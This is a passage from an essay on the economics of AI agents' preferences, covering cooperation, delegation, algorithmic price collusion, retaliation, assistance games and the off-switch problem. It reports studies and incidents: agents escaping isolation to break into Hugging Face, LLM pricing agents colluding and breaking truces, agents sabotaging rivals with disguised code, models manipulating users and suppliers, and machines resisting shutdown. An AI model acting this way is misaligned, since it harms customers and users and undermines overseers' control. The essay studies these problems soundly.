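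They also found that when preferences are visible and every possible utility function can arise, a stable population must be efficient. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* traces the reason to the "secret handshake". For example, a few newcomers might cooperate only when they recognise each other. They earn 1 against selfish agents, like everyone else, but 3 with each other, so they spread. The same paper finds that other-regarding preferences can stop being the only stable strategy if agents may commit to an action regardless of what they believe about a partner. These results therefore also depend on which rivals the model includes.

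Newcomers can do better than selfish agents even if they rarely recognize each other. If each newcomer has a 10% chance of identifying a partner correctly, and defects otherwise, two newcomers that meet each earn 1.29 points on average, more than the 1 point that selfish agents get. But unreliable signals are a bigger problem than rare ones. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if signals carry almost no information, every strict equilibrium (one where anyone who departs from it alone does worse) remains stable, however often agents receive signals. If 1% of agents are newcomers and 10% of selfish agents look like them, about 91% of the agents that look like newcomers are selfish, so cooperating on the basis of that signal would be a mistake.

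### When like meets like

Hidden cooperators can still do well if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this with an index of assortativity, *σ*. It is the probability that an agent with a new preference meets another agent with that preference, minus the probability that an agent without it meets one who has it, in the limit as the new preference becomes very rare. If agents with the new preference meet each other half the time and other agents almost never meet them, *σ* is about 0.5. Under random matching, *σ* is 0.

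A rare newcomer meets ordinary agents in a fraction 1 − *σ* of its games and its own kind in the rest. Its average is therefore:

(1 − *σ*) × points against ordinary agents + *σ* × points against its own kind

This has the same form as the utility of Homo moralis, which weighs its own points against what it would get if everyone acted as it does. If the weight *κ* on the second part equals *σ*, a population of Homo moralis already chooses the action that maximises a newcomer's average, so a newcomer who acts differently can't do better. Alger and Weibull conclude that evolution selects a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity.

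In the prisoner's dilemma, their formula implies that Homo moralis always defects if *σ* is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if it is at least 2/3. Between those values it cooperates some of the time, with probability 2/3 at *σ* = 1/2. Selfish agents are vulnerable when they would act differently from Homo moralis. At *σ* = 0.1 both defect, so selfishness survives.

The theorem assumes that agents interact in pairs, can't see each other's preferences, and play an equilibrium given how common each type is. It also assumes that Homo moralis has a single best reply to its own strategy. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the published result and a way to repair it. But it finds that even the repaired version fails if agents may mix their actions or coordinate on playing different roles. With mixing, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.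 Consistent with this, two altruists with *a* = 1/2 can also settle on cooperating with probability 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

A similar calculation applies to a developer with a large share of the market. If it supplies a fraction *m* of all agents, each of its copies meets another in that fraction of its games. If the developer wants its customers to do well on average, the Homo moralis formula applies with *m* in place of *κ*. If it has to choose one move for all its copies and all other agents cooperate, cooperating earns its customers more than defecting once *m* reaches 1/2. But any one customer would gain by switching their own copy to defection, so the developer also has to stop customers from changing the objective.

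### The market for agents

Customers can often change an agent's objective. Hadfield and Koh point out that commercial developers let businesses adjust a model's behaviour with further training, and that anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. They also note that an agent's value depends on which agents other people have bought. One type might work best with copies of itself, which would favour a dominant product. Another might sell because it is good at exploiting the first. A seller could even supply competing shops with pricing agents that are good at keeping prices high together, and so arrange collusion without the shops discussing it.

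Selection also acts among copies of a single agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards the same choice for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task in 80% of generations. A copy that always pursues the task has the best chance of being rewarded, but if all copies do so, they die out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. Their chance of lasting ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule.

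The 80/20 balance only reflects what the environment happens to reward, which doesn't make it right. If a developer tests agents where only completed tasks count, selection favours those that ignore the rule entirely. Giving the rule a fixed weight doesn't help for long, because a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Brennan and colleagues find that agents can instead learn the balance from human rewards, but that later training on tasks alone can undo this. More experience with people makes the learned balance harder to undo, though agents may start violating the rule well before that balance is lost. Designers can prevent violations with an absolute prohibition, but if the prohibition is a mistake, experience will never correct it. The exact proportions depend on rewards being all-or-nothing and the same for every copy, and the supporting experiments used only small neural networks.

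### Evolving constitutions

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep each other aligned with human interests if people no longer controlled them. In the model, each AI farmer grows either barley or hops and must trade for the other to make beer. Each decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in taking over vacant farms, which inherit their new owner's objective. Giving beer to humans slows a farmer's growth and, unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't benefit other agents. But farmers can see each other's objectives and refuse to trade with those that don't share beer with humans.

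Altruists who trade with everyone lose out to selfish farmers. Altruists who refuse to trade with selfish farmers can resist them, but a farmer who shares without enforcing this rule does equally well as long as everyone shares. Enforcement can therefore fade until selfish farmers can return. A further rule against trading with non-enforcers has the same weakness. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable, but that a recursive rule is stable if it requires farmers to refuse trade with anyone who lacks any of the rules, including the recursive rule itself.

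Recursive enforcement can repel a few selfish farmers but not a large group. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer, and a fraction *u* of farmers is selfish. Each group trades only with itself, so a selfish farmer's growth rate is proportional to *u* and an enforcer's to (1 − *u*)/2. Selfish farmers grow faster once they exceed one third of the population, whereas enforcers need more than two thirds to recover. With repeated mutations, a large population will therefore be selfish nearly all the time.

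Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcement as a solution. Pragmatic farmers share and exclude others only when they have a large enough majority, and otherwise act selfishly. In a model with two types and very rare mutations, suitable thresholds keep the population entirely pragmatic at least half the time. But humans get nothing while the pragmatists are in a minority.

Chassang also tested written versions of these rules, called constitutions, with an OpenAI language model running 100 farms for 100 rounds. The written pragmatic version was more generous than the mathematical one, and still gave humans 30% when a partner made no commitment to share. The table shows averages over ten runs.

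| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruist who enforces sharing | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Recursive enforcers gave away a larger share than simple enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatists gave about 25% more than recursive enforcers, though with ten runs the difference was only borderline significant. Sharing declined under all four constitutions. Under the first three, which started with a rule to give at least 50%, it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds.

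This decline partly reflects how the simulation worked. After each round, every farm revised its constitution to improve its performance and had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch. An agent that can't edit its own objective wouldn't drift this way, though developers under commercial pressure might make similar changes to the objective.

Something comparable happened outside a simulation in the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI evaluation found a way to exchange messages. According to Brennan and colleagues, about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chassang quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, partly because of "peers doing it", and another that called it "clearly unethical" and refused. Methods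 and mistaken beliefs about the task passed from one agent to another, though the reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves. Aims can evidently spread between agents through text, but we can't tell from one incident which aims will usually win.

### Moral AI and its users

Cooperative agents might also change the people who use them. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) let people choose between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one. Everyone can see which AI their partner has chosen. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators who get extra utility from mutual cooperation.

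With the usual payoffs and a bonus of 3, conditional cooperators who have no AI will cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Suppose they make up 40%. Everyone then defects and earns 1 point. Once moral AI is available, the equilibrium has 70% of the conditional cooperators adopting it. The other 30% keep the unconstrained AI and cooperate whenever they meet a moral one. Selfish people always defect. The average points are:

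| Person | Average points |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish person | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain most. If preferences that earn more become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls. When it falls to one sixth, nobody adopts moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the technology, the share would have stayed at 40%, because both kinds of people earned the same.

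A moral AI that others can't always recognise does less damage to cooperative preferences, because fewer people find it worth adopting. If each person sees a partner's AI only half the time, the decline stops at one third instead of one sixth. A small chance that the AI will let its user defect makes it more attractive, so people keep using it for longer and cooperative preferences decline further.

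The result changes if people can refuse to deal with a partner. In one equilibrium, everyone turns away partners with unconstrained AI, so even selfish people choose moral AI. Everybody then earns 3 points, and neither preference has an advantage. But Ao and Wu show that equilibria favouring selfish people also remain, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee the better outcome.

The model assumes that human preferences follow material success. That process may take generations, while AI products change within months. The model's moral AI is also the unconditional cooperator from the designers' table, which is the easiest kind of AI to exploit. An AI that cooperated only with other moral AIs would protect its users much as the right to refuse does.

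### People who exploit machines

People may feel little obligation to cooperative machines. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported in 2021 that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as human partners but were less willing to cooperate with the AI agents. The participants were taking advantage of the cooperation they expected, rather than defending themselves against machines they distrusted. In terms of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person might feel guilty about getting ahead of another person but not of a machine.

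*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with humans. It also cites a review of more than 160 experiments with computer players, which found that people behave more selfishly towards computers and may learn to exploit them. But in a later comparison by Karpus and colleagues, people in the United States exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while people in Japan treated the two much more alike.

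If a machine represents someone, that person bears the loss when others exploit it. Han and colleagues warn that exploitation could become normal if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user. But they also describe experiments in which a few agents that always cooperated helped stabilise cooperation among people facing repeated dilemmas. A machine that cooperates unconditionally may be useful in a group inclined to follow its example but a poor representative in a one-off deal with a stranger.

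Delegation also changes how principals behave. People bargain more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, perhaps because they have to decide in advance and can't react in anger. In games where a group loses money unless it reaches a shared target, groups that delegated to agents reached it more often. The gains were very unequal, though, and most participants said afterwards they would rather play for themselves.

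Other experiments found that delegation makes dishonesty more likely. Ao and Wu cite evidence that people ask for more dishonesty when they can give a machine a broad goal or training examples than when they must spell out each action. For example, someone unwilling to write "lie to the customer" might still write "maximise sales". Machines also complied with fully unethical instructions much more often than human agents did.

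### Safe improvements to delegated play

Rival principals may be able to reduce the damage their agents do without agreeing on who should get what. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a method called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals change their agents' instructions so that each principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, no matter how the agents would have played the original game.

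Suppose two companies' agents are dividing 10 points, and each can insist or give way. If only one insists, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both give way, they get 5 each. If both insist, they go to court and lose 5 each. The companies tell their agents to play exactly as they otherwise would, except that they walk away with nothing whenever they would have gone to court. If the agents would have clashed 10% of the time, each company gains half a point on average. If they would never have clashed, nothing changes, so the companies don't need to predict whether their agents would clash.

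The guarantee holds only if the agents continue to act as though they would each lose 5 points in a clash. If they instead notice that they would now lose nothing, insisting becomes less risky, and in the equilibrium where both agents randomise, the chance that each insists rises from 30% to 60%. Their average payoff then falls from 4.1 to 3.2, so removing the penalty for a clash leaves both principals worse off. Each principal therefore needs assurance that the other's agent has the agreed instructions and will follow them.

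### Making an objective credible

Most of these arrangements depend on agents knowing something about each other's objectives. Some of the infrastructure for this exists. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" that describes its identity, provider, version and capabilities, but Ao and Wu note that the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's likely name from its writing style, but the same model may cooperate under one prompt and defect under another.

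Publishing an objective isn't enough either. Chassang points out that even when a developer publishes a detailed constitution, outsiders can't easily check that the agent applies it to every important decision. A thorough check might also expose trade secrets. The reward-seeking experiments described earlier add another difficulty, because an agent may follow its constitution only while it believes a grader is watching.

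Selfish agents also gain by imitating a signal of good character. A restriction on what an agent can do is harder to fake. A selfish person who adopts Ao and Wu's moral AI has to cooperate like everyone else who uses it. For software, this might mean running an agent on a platform that blocks certain actions or holds a deposit, or letting others inspect its code, as with the programs that cooperate after reading each other. The assurance doesn't have to be perfect. The inequity-averse agent that needed to be about 86% sure of its partner could rely on a certificate that is wrong one time in ten, but not one time in five.

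When nobody can inspect an agent's objective, its past conduct may be the best evidence of it. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering agents to a legally accountable person or company and keeping records of what they have done. They also ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should be blacklisted forever, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. A record also becomes less informative when the agent changes, so a good reputation shouldn't pass automatically to the next version of a model, even if the name and owner stay the same.

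## Whose welfare counts, and how it is measured

Suppose an inspector read a machine's objective and found that "the machine's utility is linked to the perceived utility of others". This could describe a benevolent machine or a spiteful one, because the link could be positive or negative. "Utility" might mean how far an outcome satisfies a person's preferences, how happy it makes her, or how well her life goes. The sentence also doesn't specify who does the perceiving, and "others" might cover only the machine's owner or everyone its actions affect. A designer who has used one of the formulas discussed earlier to choose the sign and strength of the link still has to settle these other questions.

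### Rewarding the appearance of welfare

Welfare can't be measured directly, so a machine has to rely on signs of it, such as ratings or purchases. Suppose an assistant has ten hours to spend on a client. An hour of real work makes her 1 point better off and raises her rating of the assistant by 1. An hour of flattery raises the rating by 2 but doesn't make her better off. An assistant rewarded for the rating will flatter her for all ten hours. Making it care more about her welfare doesn't help, because it would still judge her welfare by the rating. If flattery took some effort, a more "altruistic" assistant would be more willing to flatter her.

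AI systems trained on human approval have sometimes won it without doing what their developers intended. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that people had trained by watching short video clips and choosing the better one. Instead of grasping a ball, it learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked the same to the people watching. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

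Training on human approval can also cause problems that are harder to recognise than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. Training on human approval made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that even when only 2% of simulated users were open to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Manipulation of so few users would hardly show up in an average satisfaction score.

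Hadfield and Koh compare a reward function to what economists call an incomplete contract, which can't cover everything the parties care about. They note that mistakes by AI shoppers would do little harm to market prices if each shopper were a small part of the market and the mistakes were independent and averaged zero. But errors from training on approval are all biased in the same direction. Even unbiased errors can add up for one person. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones", each representing its owner slightly wrongly, search an unlimited population for their owners' best match. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

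### Adding people up

Now suppose the designer can measure each person's utility perfectly. She still can't add the numbers together until she has put them on a common scale. Take two people, Ines and Tom, and two options:

| | Ines | Tom | Sum | Sum with Ines's scale tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **Option B** | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The sum is higher for B, but if we triple Ines's numbers, it is higher for A. The tripled numbers represent the same preferences, including her preferences between gambles, so none of her choices could show which scale is right.

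A common remedy is to give each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. But then the ranking of A and B depends on which other options are listed. If we add an option C that gives both people 0, the rescaled totals are 1.4 for A and 1.5 for B. If C instead gives Ines 1 and Tom −8, the totals are about 1.86 for A and 1 for B. Adding C can therefore change which option ranks first, even though nobody would choose C in either case. The designer could instead multiply the utilities. The products are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and tripling Ines's scale triples both, so B stays ahead. But multiplication needs a zero point for each person, usually what they get if the two fail to agree. If Ines could get 0.5 on her own and Tom nothing, the products of their gains would be 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B, so Ines's better fallback would shift the choice to A, the option she prefers.

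The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a designer who accepts a few plausible conditions has to use a weighted sum. Each person must rank gambles by expected utility, and so must the machine. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the machine must be indifferent too. It follows that the machine's utility can depend only on the people's expected utilities. Now toss a fair coin between any two options. Each person's expected utility is halfway between the two, and so is the machine's. A function that always takes midpoints to midpoints is linear, so the machine must be maximising

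*U* = *w*₁ × Ines's utility + *w*₂ × Tom's utility + a constant

If the machine must also prefer whatever makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the weights are positive.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we triple Ines's scale and divide her weight by three, the totals go back to 3 and 3.5. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone decides how one of Ines's units compares with one of Tom's, and the theorem doesn't provide that comparison. Critics such as Amartya Sen and John Weymark added that the utilities in the theorem only represent choices between gambles. A cautious person and a bold one could have equally good lives but very different utility functions.

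Some people reject the condition that a machine rank gambles by expected utility. If one that has a single dose of a medicine for two equally sick patients gives them equal weight, it will be indifferent between giving the dose to the first patient and tossing a coin for it, because the expected total is the same. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. A designer who agrees with him has to drop the condition or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

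### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Harsanyi's formula works for any list of people, and the designer chooses who is on it. If the list includes only the sellers, two pricing agents that each gave the other's profit the same weight as their own would charge the monopoly price, much like the Kantian pricing algorithms discussed earlier.

Language models reach such prices without any concern for each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told that the competitor was a machine. In this market, which Lu and colleagues later borrowed, competing firms would charge 1.47 and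 a monopolist 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects on prices. A prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought prices close to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. A prompt mentioning that lower prices sell more goods led to lower prices, though still above 1.47. Fish and her co-authors also told the agents that earlier profit is better than later profit, which should make a rational cartel less stable. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it.

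To find out why, the researchers looked at the notes each agent wrote to itself. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence of this kind, the agent set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the original experiment with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, roughly 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and its profits were a little over 40% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

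Whether this would happen in a real market depends on who is selling. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar game, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
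| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives regulators reason to doubt that a handful of different sellers is enough to prevent collusion. In markets with four sellers, agents that all ran on Claude or all on Gemini captured 72–79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. DeepSeek agents captured 24% and GPT agents none, though the GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Gemini gained little from setting high prices because the models that set lower prices took more of the profit.

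The set-up around a model also affects prices, and an authority that inspected only the model and its prompt would miss this effect. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price each round after reading the full history of both firms' prices could keep prices high. Agents that only occasionally updated a range of prices, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive level.

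High prices alone don't prove that there is a cartel, because members of a cartel also expect to be punished if they undercut the others. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing what its rival does in each version. If both charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next round. Even a firm maximizing only its current profit would make about a third of that cut. Of nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several others charged high prices out of fixed habits, such as anchoring on the currency unit, and most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. This complicates Fish and her colleagues' finding, since an agent may fear a price war that its rival would never start.

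Tran and Yu argue that the two situations need different remedies, because a company could correct an agent that misreads its market, but an enforced cartel will resist any single member's correction. Keppo and colleagues reply in effect that shoppers lose the same amount either way, and that authorities also judge human cartels by their conduct.

Agents that can talk to each other collude more openly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes games in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same product. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they read a public listings board and matched each other's prices to the penny.

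Something similar happened when Andon Labs, an AI testing company, had models run simulated vending-machine businesses. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that its successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among three newer models, so not all capable agents have this tendency.

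### Machines that punish

Reciprocity helps enforce whatever the parties have agreed on, including overcharging their customers. Cartels need members who retaliate against price cuts, so a machine version of Homo reciprocans would make a good cartel member. In one of Tran and Yu's experiments, a small model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this model then earned cartel profits, and in four of nine training runs they punished each other's cuts enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable.

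There is still a serious case for building retaliation into machines. The public goods experiments showed that contributions tend to collapse when nobody can punish free-riders. A partner who will never meet the machine again has nothing to fear if it punishes only when it benefits from doing so, but a machine that punishes as an end in itself may deter that partner.

Such a machine will make mistakes, however, and they can greatly lower its score. Suppose two machines play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and very occasionally one makes the wrong move. After one accidental defection, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points instead of 3. A second accident can leave them both defecting, or restore cooperation. Over a long enough time, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose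 by tossing coins. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that some forgiveness prevents most of this loss. With these payoffs, a player can forgive up to a third of defections without making it profitable for the other player to exploit that forgiveness.

Mistaken blame is likely whenever cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of a machine's partners cheat, and it detects 90% of the cheats but also wrongly suspects 5% of the honest partners. Out of 1,000 partners, it will punish 18 cheats and 49 honest ones. A machine can also be deceived about who did what, and it shouldn't punish anyone if it can't tell who lied to it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which one was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept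 choosing correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Anthropic also showed how quickly such a conflict can grow. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the system and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some disguised their hostile code as another agent's, so any retaliation would have hit the wrong target. This happened even though no agent was cheating and each was doing what its instructions required.

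Some of the agents worked this out and either apologised and called a truce or asked a human to step in. Mythos 5 did so in 98% of runs, whereas in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end. This is encouraging, but the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and a more capable agent can do more damage before it discovers its mistake.

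A machine that values retaliation for its own sake could also retaliate against the people in charge of it. In Rabin's formula, a player is unkind if he gives another player less than he could have. An operator who shuts down a machine in the middle of a profitable task has done that, so a machine with this objective would have a reason to punish him. The formula makes no exception for an operator who was entitled to shut the machine down.

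### Serving preferences the machine doesn't know

Many of these problems arise because the designer gives the machine a fixed measure of welfare and the machine pursues it too confidently. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed instead that the machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, had already set out the mathematics. It describes what they now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.

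A machine in an assistance game treats a rating as evidence of what its owner wants, whereas the flattering assistant treated a high rating as the goal. A rating obtained through flattery is worthless as evidence. The machine also has a reason to let people stop it, which Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues examined in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine has a plan that its owner will value at 10 if it suits her and at −20 if it doesn't, and it is 90% sure that the plan suits her. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the machine lets her decide, and she stops the plan exactly when it doesn't suit her, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the machine does better by letting her switch it off.

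The incentive to defer depends on how much the machine trusts her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 9 − 11*e*, which is less than 7 once she errs more than 18% of the time. If the machine is 99% sure that the plan suits her, it will defer only if her error rate is below about 2%. So it defers less as it learns more, which is fine if it has learned correctly. If its model of her is wrong, it may become certain of something false and stop deferring to her.

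Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) extended the theory in *AssistanceZero* by training an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told what the houses should look like. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than earlier methods could handle. The assistant did better than ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation, and people needed fewer actions to finish a house with its help. A house in Minecraft is in plain view, but the theory looks less reassuring when the machine has information that people lack. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber and colleagues prove that a machine may then avoid being switched off even if it has the same goals as its perfectly rational owner. Letting the two exchange limited messages can make the machine defer less.

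The perception problem takes another form in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the best possible assistant sometimes has to hide information from the person it is helping, for instance to learn what she prefers by seeing how she chooses without that information. She would find it hard to tell this deception, which is for her benefit, from deception that is not.

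Mossakowski and Grass object that this arrangement has the machine look after human goals while people ignore the machine's, so it has no robust reason to stay cooperative once it is stronger than people. They would include AI systems' own preferences in the rewards and negotiate updates with those systems. Russell could answer that a machine whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences has nothing to ask for in return. That is correct about the machine in the theory, but it does not cover a machine that acquired other goals in training, and it would be a poor answer to a machine whose own welfare mattered morally. Whether any present system has such welfare is unsettled, so the designer's list of "others" may also be too short because it leaves out AI systems.

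### Several people to serve

Assistance games were designed for one person. With several, the machine must weight each person's welfare, as in Harsanyi's formula, and people can gain by influencing the weights. If a household robot gives more help to whoever seems to care most, everyone in the house has a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply here, so no reasonable method can rule out such tactics altogether. It also finds that people mislead the machine less if they have to show their preferences through real choices, because pretending then means giving up something they want.

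Disagreement about facts causes another difficulty, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose Ines thinks the chance of a wet summer is 80% and Tom thinks it is 20%, and they share a machine that initially gives them equal weight. Andrew Critch and Russell showed in 2017 that an arrangement both would consider the best available has to shift weight towards whoever predicts better. After a wet summer, Ines's weight would be 0.8 and Tom's 0.2. Both would agree to this in advance, since each expects their own weight to rise, but Tom might regret it after a wet summer.

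It also isn't obvious that a machine should weigh everyone equally. Russell imagines a robot that leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently, and nobody would buy such a robot. One that served only its owner would sell well, but it would lie to her colleagues or jump every queue for her. A usable machine has to give its owner some priority without ignoring everyone else, and neither the theorem nor the theory of assistance specifies how much.

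### Norms instead of preferences

Preferences may be the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences don't capture what people value, partly because people often can't compare their values on one scale, like the person who couldn't choose between the pyramids and the panda. They propose that a machine follow the norms that suit its social role, as we expect a doctor or an accountant to. The people affected would negotiate those norms, and could agree that a negotiating agent must not lie, for example, even if they disagreed about how much Ines's gains count against Tom's.

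Norms deal well with several of the difficulties above. A rule against lying to customers doesn't require a common scale of welfare, and flattery doesn't satisfy it. Norms also specify when someone is entitled to refuse a machine something, which the reciprocity formula couldn't do. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation. Sellers might agree on a norm against undercutting competitors if their customers were excluded. Children, animals and future generations can't take part at all. And as with the product of utilities, those who can do well without an agreement will get better terms.

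When people apply old norms to situations that nobody foresaw, they will also have to ask what the norms were for, which is usually someone's welfare. So under the proposal, preferences play a smaller part in the machine's decisions, but they still matter when people write and interpret the rules.

### What developers have published

AI developers already publish documents that resemble such role norms. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should follow instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and its users, but should still care about everyone else. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also says that, during the current period of AI development, Claude should generally put not undermining human oversight above its other values.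 If the people responsible for Claude want to stop it, it may object openly, but it should not resist by deception or sabotage.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users, and aim to prevent serious harm to users and others. The model should not set out to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to, and it must not adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The *Model Spec* thus treats other people's welfare mostly as a limit on what the model may do for its user, while Anthropic also wants Claude to care about other people for their own sake.

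Neither document contains a formula for weighing one person's interests against another's. Both rely on the model's judgement, which can fail under pressure to make money. The three models that didn't collude in Andon Labs' September 2026 test all deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better deals, Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four competitive games, kept goods it hadn't paid for.
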